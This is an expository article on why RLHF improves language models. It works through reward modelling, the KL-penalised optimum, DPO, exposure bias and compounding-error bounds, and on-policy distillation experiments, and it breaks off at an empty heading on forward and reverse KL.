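# Why RLHF improves language models: explanations from distribution shift and reward-model generalisation

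## What RLHF does and what needs explaining

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a single score, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama also used RLHF.

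Researchers mostly agree that RLHF works but disagree about why. Developers could skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which take a lot of computing and are hard to get right, and train directly on the comparisons or on good answers that people have written. Yet RLHF usually gives better results. One family of explanations starts from distribution shift. A model learns from text that others wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, and RLHF gives it practice at that. Another family starts from generalisation. Judging an answer may be easier to learn than producing one, so a reward model trained on limited data may still be right about answers that were not in that data. Both explanations depend on details of the training procedure.

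### From raw text to a reward model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response, π(y | x). In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy. Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text. The model gains a lot of knowledge this way, but predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from doing what a user asks.

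Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows that difference with example responses, usually written by people. For one example, training minimises the loss

L_SFT = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Summed over the dataset, this is maximum likelihood estimation, which searches for the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. During training, the earlier tokens after the bar come from the demonstrator, but when the model generates text, they are its own. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, blamed this mismatch for some of the poor quality of likelihood-trained summaries. They also pointed out that the loss does not distinguish inventing a fact from choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate bad demonstrations as well as good ones.

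SFT can still teach a model what reinforcement learning alone cannot, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of post-training, describes a search agent that wrote malformed queries when it was trained without SFT. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave reinforcement learning a difference in reward to learn from.

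Next come the comparisons. In the InstructGPT project about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn such choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose, and nearly all RLHF work borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a target reward r⋆(x, y), the score that people's judgements express, and that only the difference between two target rewards affects the choice:

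P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x, y₁) − r⋆(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses have equal target rewards, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Nobody observes the target reward, and a group of labellers who want different things may not have one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that assuming a single target reward is unreasonable for pooled judgements, but they still assume one for most of their analysis. The field as a whole treats the assumption in much the same way.

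The reward model r(x, y) is an estimate of r⋆. Developers usually take a copy of the SFT model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. Writing y_w for the response that the labeller preferred and y_l for the one that lost, they train it to minimise

L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

where E is the average over the comparisons. This is maximum likelihood again, now applied to choices between responses and not to the responses themselves. Since only differences enter the loss, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons can never reveal how good an answer is on an absolute scale, a point that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stress in their statistical survey. The fit is also rougher than the formula might suggest. When Ouyang and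 colleagues split their labellers into groups, a reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of a group it had not seen 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so there was not much more to predict.

### The penalised objective and its optimum

The last stage trains the policy in a repeated loop. Each iteration samples a response to a prompt from the current policy, scores it with the reward model, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. The standard algorithm in early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. Responses sampled from the model being trained are called on-policy data.

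A high score by itself is a risky target, because the reward model is only an estimate. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, normally the SFT model from which it started. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the responses y now come from π. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that are improbable under the reference model. The number β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for this KL penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

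The best possible policy under this objective has an exact formula. For each prompt it is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Solve the formula for r, substitute the result into the objective, and for each prompt the objective becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

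The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are the same, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response with reference probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its reward. Between two responses with nonzero reference probability, a reward difference of d multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward one by exp(d/β), so halving β squares the multiplier. In practice nobody can compute Z(x), because it sums over every possible text. PPO uses sampling and only approaches the optimum that the formula describes, so a real run may stop short of it or never find a good response that is very rare at the start.

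### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is the ordinary answer, and the reference model gives it 90% of the time. B is better, but the model gives it 9% of the time. C has the highest score, but the model gives it only 1% of the time.

| Response | Reference probability | Learned reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.815 | 0.066 |
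| B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.037 | 0.802 |

With β = 0.5, the factors exp(r/β) are about 1.49, 2.72 and 6.05. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1.343, 0.245 and 0.060, which sum to Z = 1.648. Dividing by Z gives the fourth column. C has become almost four times as probable, but A still has most of the probability, and the average learned reward has risen only from 0.234 to 0.270. With β = 0.1, the factors are 7.4, 148 and 8,103. C then has four-fifths of the probability, and the average learned reward is 0.80. The KL divergence from the reference model is 3.4, compared with 0.04 at β = 0.5.

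C leads A by 0.7, so under the Bradley-Terry formula people would choose C over A about 67% of the time if the scores were right. The optimal policy at β = 0.1 nonetheless answers with C about twelve times as often as with A. This policy maximises the objective, and it would still do so if the score of 0.9 were a mistake.

### Direct preference optimisation

The optimum also offers a way round the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearranged the formula to read

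r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

and put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the unmanageable term β · log Z(x) appears on both sides of the difference and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

L_DPO = −E[log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))]

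Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises this on the fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling. The policy's probability ratios serve as the reward. In the example with β = 0.5, β · log(π_opt/π_ref) is about −0.05 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.65 for C. Each value is the learned reward minus 0.25, so the differences between them match those between the learned rewards.

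DPO in this form is offline preference training, meaning that it uses only the human comparisons. Online preference training also samples new responses from the language model and has a reward model score them, which need not involve new human labels. In the online version of DPO, the reward model picks the winner and the loser from among the language model's own responses.

### Three claims behind "RLHF helps"

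"RLHF helps" can mean that it improves on the pretrained model, on SFT, or on offline training with the same comparisons. Some of these claims need much more explanation than others.

InstructGPT is the classic evidence for the first two. Its training used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked responses for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3), and 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The improvement over the pretrained model is very large, but part of it came from SFT, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

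InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2). This comparison is more relevant, but InstructGPT also learned, through the reward model, from ranked responses to 33,000 prompts, and the SFT model did not. Comparisons may simply teach things that demonstrations do not, in which case any sensible method of using them would have done as well.

The claim about offline training rules out that explanation, because both methods use the same comparisons and the same starting model. It is far from obvious that training a reward model first should still help, since a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons that trained it. The early evidence didn't suggest that it helps, either. Rafailov and colleagues found that, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or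 beat it at summarisation and simple dialogue.

Later comparisons mostly favour online training, but many are hard to interpret. Some compare DPO with PPO, which changes the optimiser as well as the data. In others, the reward model was trained on many more comparisons than the offline method, so online training's advantage needs no special explanation. Swamy and colleagues removed both problems by using the DPO loss for both online and offline training, with the same SFT checkpoint, comparisons of Reddit summaries and number of training steps. Online training still did better. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found the same on dialogue data, using a large reward model in place of human judges. This is the result that most needs explaining, although both teams used small Pythia models, with 1.4 or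 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap may differ at the scale of a commercial assistant.

For mathematics, code and agent work, developers now often use reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers instead of RLHF, as in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes this choice to avoiding the noise of a learned reward model. Developers still use RLHF to improve open-ended quality that no program can check, as in the final stage of the open training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026).

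### Three mismatches

Explanations of RLHF lean heavily on the phrase "distribution shift", and it covers at least three different problems.

Exposure bias arises within a response. SFT trains the model to predict each token after text that someone else wrote, but in use the model continues its own text. One odd choice early on leaves it continuing text unlike its training data, where further errors are more likely and can compound.

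Reward shift is a problem for the reward model. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, describe it by writing down two distributions. The reward model learns from prompts and responses with the distribution

D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y | x)

where ρ_label is the distribution of the prompts that labellers saw, and π_ref here stands for whichever model or mixture of models wrote the responses. During and after RLHF, the responses that matter follow

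D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) · π_θ(y | x)

where π_θ is the current policy and ρ the distribution of prompts in use. As π_θ moves away from π_ref, the reward model has to score responses of kinds that it rarely or never saw in training.

The other factor in the same two formulas gives prompt shift, the difference between ρ_label and ρ. A reward model may have been trained on everyday English requests and then be used to score answers about tax law. This can happen even if the policy never changes, and no KL penalty on the responses will prevent it. *Rufus-Air* shows how easily the prompts and the reward model can come from different sources in practice. Its RLHF stage takes 75,815 prompts from one public dataset, ignores that dataset's preference labels, and scores the policy's responses with an open reward model trained by another project.

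Training a model on responses sampled from its own policy addresses exposure bias, because the model practises on its own text, including its mistakes, which it never does in SFT. But this can cause reward shift, because RLHF scores those responses with a reward model whose training data came from an earlier policy. In the three-response example, if labellers compared pairs of responses from the reference model, C would appear in about 2% of the pairs. The policy at β = 0.1 produces C 80% of the time, so most of its responses would depend on a score based on very little evidence.

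SFT does not have this problem because it uses no reward model. A high β keeps the problem small, but it also keeps the policy close to the reference model's behaviour. A more direct solution is to have labellers compare samples from the new policy and retrain the reward model on their answers. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons still used samples from the supervised models.

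## Training a model on its own outputs: the compounding-error argument

The case for training a model on its own text comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns a task by copying an expert. Robotics researchers found early on that errors can compound in such a system. If a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver, nearly all of its training data shows the road from the middle of the lane. Once the car drifts towards the edge, the recordings no longer cover its situation, so it steers worse and drifts further. SFT has the same structure, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and whoever wrote the demonstrations as the expert.

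### From T²ε to Tε

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much this drift can worsen performance. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result and offers a remedy.

Suppose that a policy takes T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and that in the states an expert would reach it departs from the expert's choice with probability ε. Until its first mistake the policy is on the expert's path, so the chance of a mistake by step t is at most tε. After that mistake the assumptions promise nothing, because ε describes only the expert's states. In the worst case the policy pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and the total is at most

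ε + 2ε + … + Tε = εT(T + 1)/2 ≤ T²ε

If the policy returned to the expert's path straight after each mistake, the total would be only Tε. The difference is large even for a short response. The table gives the expected number of bad tokens when ε = 0.001. In the middle column, a mistake makes its own token and the next nine bad.

| Length T | No recovery | Recovery after 10 tokens | Immediate recovery |
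|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 3.9 | 0.4 |

The average of 18.8 bad tokens per response comes from a very uneven distribution. About 82% of the 200-token responses contain no mistakes, and the remaining 18% contain about 104 bad tokens each. Doubling the response length almost quadruples the average number of bad tokens if the model can't recover from a mistake, but only doubles it if the model can.

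The T²ε bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen, whose formula fits a task in which one mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake cancels it. With the same ε and a length of 200, the formula gives about 18 mistakes.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts as SFT does, with a policy trained on the expert's runs. The current policy then attempts the task, and the expert records what it would have done in each state the policy reached. These records are added to the dataset, a new policy is trained on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The dataset therefore includes states that the policy reached through its own mistakes, paired with the expert's correct actions.

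If a policy has an error rate of ε on the states it reaches itself, its total cost over T steps is at most uTε higher than the expert's. Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with T. When one wrong action ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

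The table's comparison slightly favours DAgger because it uses the same ε throughout. In the T²ε bound, ε is the error rate on the expert's states, while in DAgger's bound it is the error rate on the learner's states, which are more varied and may be harder to learn. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states may therefore have a higher one on the learner's. In practice, DAgger beat earlier imitation methods on both tasks Ross and colleagues tried, steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

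### The reward model in the expert's role

Like DAgger, RLHF collects training data by sampling from the current policy. The reward model's scores take the place of the expert's labels. They are the only new information about what the policy should have written, and they are much less informative than DAgger's labels. For a 200-token response, DAgger's expert would supply the correct next token at each of the 200 states, whereas the reward model supplies one number for the whole response. PPO then has to estimate from many samples which tokens raised or lowered that number.

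The argument carries over to RLHF only if the reward model accurately scores responses that contain the policy's own mistakes. Suppose the policy makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of an answer, then either corrects it or builds on it. Training teaches recovery only if the reward model scores the corrected answer higher. If the reward model cannot detect the slip, training on such responses does not teach the policy to correct it. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers without visible corrections, training makes the policy worse at recovering. The reward model's scores must also stay reliable as the policy changes, which is the problem of reward shift.

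RLHF also differs from DAgger in that it only reweights the SFT model's responses, so it cannot add a correction that this model never writes, whereas DAgger's expert can supply an action that the learner would never have tried. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes which prefixes a model reaches from whether useful next tokens have enough probability there. A model's own samples show which prefixes it reaches, while text from a better writer can raise the probability of next tokens that the model would rarely choose by itself.

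The argument explains RLHF's advantage over SFT more easily than online training's advantage over offline training. If labellers compared samples from the SFT model, then offline DPO also trains on that model's text, including its mistakes. Online training improves on this only to the extent that the policy has since moved away from the SFT model.

### How much of the gain could this be?

RLHF can improve on SFT in two ways. It can bring the model's own samples up to the standard of the demonstrations, which SFT is meant to do but may not because of exposure bias. It can also raise them above that standard, because the reward can be high for answers that no demonstrator wrote. If the demonstrations are already close to the best quality the reward model can detect, RLHF can't raise samples far above them, and much of its gain may come from correcting exposure bias.

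A plot of reward-model scores in Meta's report on Llama 2 seems to support this. The version of the model fine-tuned on annotators' demonstrations already scores close to the RLHF versions.

This is weak evidence. The models generated the responses being scored, so the SFT model's scores already reflect any harm from exposure bias. If they are close to the RLHF scores, the total gain was small by this measure, and the part that came from correcting exposure bias can't have been larger than the total. To separate the two kinds of gain, one would also need to score the human demonstrations. Exposure bias and other failures of imitation could explain a rise from the SFT model's scores to the demonstrations' scores, but exposure bias could not explain a rise beyond them.

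### Error accumulation in GPT-2

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to measure the effect in language models in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They gave the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a maximum length of 512 tokens. Another GPT-2, fine-tuned on the Wikipedia text, stood in for the expert. At each token they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from the expert's, once on the real passages and once on the model's own continuations. The average on the real passages is ε. Without compounding, the total error over l generated tokens should be lε.

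The total grew faster than that, almost quadratically. With ordinary sampling, GPT-2 had 39% more error than lε. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it had 61% more, and its text was far more repetitive. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts held-out text, barely reflected the problem. Its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on real text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on generated text. A developer who watched only the SFT loss could therefore miss exposure bias almost completely.

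The effect is less alarming than the shape of the curve suggests. Over several hundred tokens, the T²ε bound allows an excess of tens of thousands of percent. GPT-2's excess was between 25% and 70% across all decoding methods, which is close to no compounding on that scale. The stand-in expert is also questionable because it is a language model trained on real articles, and its probabilities may be uninformative after several hundred tokens of repetitive text. Arora and colleagues cite contrary evidence from He and colleagues, who found in 2019 that language models tend to recover from such deviations without special training. The experiment is good evidence that compounding existed in a small pretrained model, but it gives little indication of how much remains in the far larger models that developers now fine-tune.

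### Why log loss can avoid the problem

The T²ε bound takes ε as given. In practice, ε depends on the training data and the loss, and longer demonstrations contain more tokens to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) account for this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* In imitation learning, behaviour cloning means supervised training on an expert's actions, and with log loss it is the same as SFT.

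Since SFT is maximum likelihood estimation over complete responses, a standard result gives

D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

Here D is the Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the learner's distribution over complete responses and the expert's. The number of demonstrations is n, and |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent (a similar bound holds when there are infinitely many). The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and the length T does not appear in it.

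If the expert is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that

expert's reward − learner's reward ≤ 4R · D² ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where both rewards are averages and R is the largest possible total reward. If a judge gives each response a single grade between 0 and 1, then R = 1 and the length drops out completely. If every token can earn up to 1, then R = T and the loss grows in proportion to T, which is what DAgger was supposed to be needed for.

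In the proof, a response counts as bad if the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in it. Up to their first disagreement they follow the same path, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whether the text comes from the expert or the learner. Switching from the expert's text to the learner's therefore adds no extra factor, whereas in the older analysis it added a factor of T.

In the earlier example, the error rate per token, ε, was fixed at 0.001, so 18% of 200-token responses and 33% of 400-token responses contained a mistake. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, however, the guarantee for a given number of demonstrations is the same at both lengths. ε can fall as responses get longer, and at 400 tokens an ε of 0.0005 brings the share of responses with a mistake back to 18%.

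These conditions are demanding. The policy class must contain the expert, and training must find the policy in that class that makes the demonstrations most probable. The policy must also use the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does, because otherwise longer responses would mean more parameters to learn.

Human writers are also not deterministic, since the same person may word the same answer differently on another day. For a stochastic expert, whose choices are partly random, the bound is of the order of

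√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ) / n

where σ² measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its expected reward, and is never more than R². With one grade per response, the length still does not matter. But learning is slower, because halving the first term takes four times as many demonstrations, while halving the deterministic bound takes only twice as many. If every token earns a reward, the number of demonstrations can grow with T² in the worst case. It grows only in proportion to T if no single token changes the expected reward by much.

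Foster and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, no online method can improve on these guarantees for every policy class, even if it can query the expert in any state it reaches. This removes the usual theoretical reason for preferring DAgger to SFT, at least with regard to length.

Foster and colleagues do find cases in which online training helps for other reasons. In one two-step problem, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can repair a bad first one. An offline learner has to learn the pattern, while an online learner can get it wrong and learn the repair. In a similar problem, the learner finds out how much each action would gain or lose compared with the expert's choice. This information helps greatly in states the learner reached itself, but not at all when it is added to the expert's recorded runs. RLHF most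 resembles this second problem, because a reward model evaluates responses rather than demonstrating better ones. However, Foster and colleagues call their constructions somewhat contrived, and a reward model gives less information than the theorem assumes.

Foster and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory where its conditions hold. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so the policy class contained the expert, and the imitator did no worse on longer runs in a walking simulation and an Atari game. It did get worse with length in the one language-like task, closing a string of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which has to be more complex for longer strings.

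### When no available policy matches the expert

A language model trained on human writing probably cannot represent the writers exactly, and a small model trained on a large model's text often cannot represent the large model exactly. Statisticians call this misspecification. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) ask whether a learner in this situation does nearly as well as the best policy its model class can represent.

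Training with log loss may not find a policy close to the best one available. They construct examples in which the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of at most d from the expert, but log-loss training finds one whose squared distance is on the order of dT, up to a ceiling. With d = 0.001 and T = 200, the squared distance is at most 0.001 for the best policy and roughly 0.2 for the trained one. More demonstrations do not remove the difference. Errors can therefore compound because the model cannot express what it imitates, not simply because it trained on someone else's text.

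Rohatgi and colleagues show that on-policy training does not, in general, fix this. Any objective that adds up separate losses for each token can suffer the same factor of T, including the objectives of online imitation methods. Another statistical procedure avoids the factor, but it requires an optimisation that is impractical for real models. For a simple class of autoregressive models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can improve much on this factor, under a standard assumption from cryptography. The result about token-by-token objectives does not cover RLHF, which rewards complete responses, but that alone is no reason to think RLHF does better.

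The expected number of bad tokens can grow quadratically with response length, but the quadratic bound has also been applied to a quantity that grows at most linearly. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) considers a student model trained on a teacher's responses of length L, and derives that the total variation distance between the two models' complete responses grows as L²ε. The first-mistake argument bounds that distance by Lε, and it can never exceed 1.

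### Whether a model can undo a mistake

DAgger's advantage depends on the learner being able to recover from mistakes, and Swamy and colleagues object that the comparison with driving fails on this point. A car can steer back to the middle of the lane, but a language model can only append tokens, so a wrong token stays in the response. If one false statement spoils an answer, even a perfect writer who took over at the next token could not save it. In the uTε bound, u is then as large as the whole reward, so training on the model's own prefixes has no guaranteed advantage.

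How serious this is depends on how errors are measured. If we count the tokens on which the policy departs from the expert, u is at most 1 in any task, because an expert who takes over makes no further departures. If we measure the quality of the finished response, u depends on whether later text can make up for earlier text. Later text can't fix an invented name in a one-sentence summary. A reasoning model, which writes out its working before giving an answer, can get a sum wrong, then check and correct it a few lines later. The wrong tokens remain, but they don't lower the measured quality if only the final answer counts.

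This is a good reply for long reasoning and for agents that can retry a failed action. It is much less convincing for the short Reddit summaries on which Swamy and colleagues found that online training beat offline training. Those summaries leave little room for errors to compound or be corrected, so exposure bias is unlikely to explain that result.

### On-policy distillation as a test

Comparing SFT with RLHF cannot isolate exposure bias, because RLHF also adds human preference data. Comparing on-policy with off-policy distillation avoids this problem. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates responses and learns to match a stronger teacher model's next-token probabilities at every position in them. Off-policy distillation can use the same teacher and the same loss on text that the teacher wrote. Neither method adds human preference data, so if everything else stays the same,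 any difference in the results must come from whose text the student trained on.

The usual loss is KL(π ‖ π_T) at each token of the student's text, where π_T is the teacher. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, show how closely this resembles RLHF. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[log(π_T/π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

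The right-hand side is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and log(π_T/π_ref) as the reward. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives π_T. Unlike a reward model's score, this reward is available for every token, and nobody has to estimate it from comparisons.

On-policy distillation is also close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert that relabels each state. But the teacher may not be good at recovering from mistakes. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) explains that the teacher predicts the next token after the student's text, which may already contain an error. The most probable continuation of a faulty proof may be another faulty line. In one variant, the teacher also receives a reference solution so that its probabilities reflect a correct path.

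Developers disagree about whether training on the student's own text is worthwhile. According to Wu and colleagues, Qwen3 (2025) used off-policy and then on-policy distillation, and MiMo-V2-Flash used on-policy distillation from several specialised teachers. GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also used on-policy distillation from multiple teachers, while MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash used SFT on teachers' text.

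Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran perhaps the cleanest comparison so far. They distilled Llama models with 8 billion parameters into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, and repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5 models. They independently varied whether the teacher or the student generated the training text, the learning rate and the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL, KL(π_T ‖ π), penalises the student most for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_T), penalises it most for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Earlier studies usually combined the student's text with reverse KL and the teacher's text with forward KL, so they could not separate the effect of the text's source from that of the KL direction.

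In the main Llama experiments, the best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Forward KL reached between 71% and 73% with either model's text. Reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and did better on the student's text. This may be because its gradient multiplies each token's contribution by the student's own probability for that token, so training does little to raise the probability of a token the student almost never produces, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. Some of the apparent benefit of on-policy training may therefore come from avoiding the combination of reverse KL and the teacher's text.

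Piskorz and colleagues also tested the popular claim that on-policy training protects a model's existing abilities. At the lower learning rate, average performance on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a learning rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and the source of the text made little difference. Training on the student's own text had one consistent benefit, which was better performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task. This would be expected if practice on its own text helped the student in unfamiliar situations, but the benefit did not reliably persist after further reinforcement learning.

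*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found forward KL less dependable. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on its own text collapsed with forward KL, while reverse KL was stable and gave the best score on a mathematics competition. Piskorz and colleagues report that their main conclusions also hold on tasks with longer reasoning, so reasoning length alone does not obviously explain the disagreement. The experiments differ in their models, tasks and training settings, any of which could matter.

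Compounding errors should be worst for agents, whose actions change what they encounter next. Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They used reinforcement learning to train several copies of one model as experts in different domains, then distilled the experts into a single student that began as another copy of that model. One set of experts covered mathematics, instruction following and an agent task. The other covered three agent tasks: carrying out household instructions in a text-based world, shopping on a simulated website and querying databases. They used four models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuned the learning rate separately for each method.

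The table gives some of the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The first column of scores is for a mathematics competition that the first set of experts covered. The other two columns give the average change, in percentage points, on benchmarks outside the experts' domains.

| Method | Text used in training | AIME 2024 score | Other domains, mixed experts | Other domains, agent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
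| SFT | Teacher's | 41.7 | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Distillation with full teacher probabilities | Teacher's | 42.5 | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| Student responses within recorded teacher histories | Both | 41.4 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | 41.0 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

All four methods recovered nearly all of the experts' gains in their own domains, including on the agent tasks. On-policy distillation used 14.8 times as many GPU-hours as SFT for the mixed experts and 23.1 times as many for the agent experts. Xie and colleagues describe performance in other domains as similar across methods too. For this model, though, the two methods that used the student's text scored roughly one to four points higher in those domains, a small advantage but in the direction the exposure-bias argument predicts.

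Xie and colleagues also revisited four published comparisons in which on-policy distillation had outperformed SFT. When they tuned each method's learning rate separately and trained the SFT models only on successful teacher responses, the advantage of on-policy distillation shrank substantially in every case. In their own experiments, the learning rate alone changed SFT's validation score by up to 11.3 points, so the effects of poor tuning can easily be mistaken for exposure bias. However, keeping only successful responses gives SFT some information about which answers are right, so this test isolates the effect of whose text the model trains on less cleanly than Piskorz and colleagues' comparison does.

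These results make it unlikely that exposure bias accounts for most of what RLHF adds, but they probably understate its importance for SFT on human writing. The teachers came from the same model family as the student, or even from the same starting model, so their text was probably much closer to the student's own than human writing is. A model trained on human demonstrations, as InstructGPT was, may more often encounter text unlike its training data when it continues its own output. Even a perfect student in these experiments would only match its teacher, while RLHF can reward an answer that is better than any demonstration.

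## What a reward can teach that demonstrations cannot

Suppose that 70% of the demonstrations for some kind of prompt are good and 30% are careless. SFT weights every demonstration equally, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the policy with the lowest SFT loss gives a careless answer 30% of the time. More demonstrations from the same people only bring the policy closer to that rate.

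Suppose that a reward model scores good answers 1 point higher than bad ones, and that RLHF starts from this SFT model with β = 0.25. The optimal policy's odds of a good answer are the SFT model's odds multiplied by exp(1/0.25), or about 54.6. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 127:1, so the share of good answers rises from 70% to 99%. With β = 1, the same reward gap raises the share to 86%.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 1 means that labellers choose the good answer over the careless one only 73% of the time. The policy becomes far more consistent than the labellers because the reward model averages over many comparisons and a low β then amplifies the averaged preference.

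A simpler way to use the same judgements is to fine-tune on the winning answers. If the SFT model writes both answers in each comparison, 49% of the pairs contain two good answers, 9% contain two careless ones and 42% contain one of each. The good answer wins 73% of the mixed pairs, so about 80% of the winners are good. Labellers who never made a mistake would raise this only to 91%, because the other 9% of pairs contain no good answer.

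In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred responses from two comparison datasets, then trained it further on the comparisons with DPO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the DPO model's responses to the SFT model's 71% of the time for summaries and 69% for dialogue. The DPO model had more training, so the test is not perfectly controlled, but fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone seems to leave much of the information in the comparisons unused.

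### Forward and reverse KL

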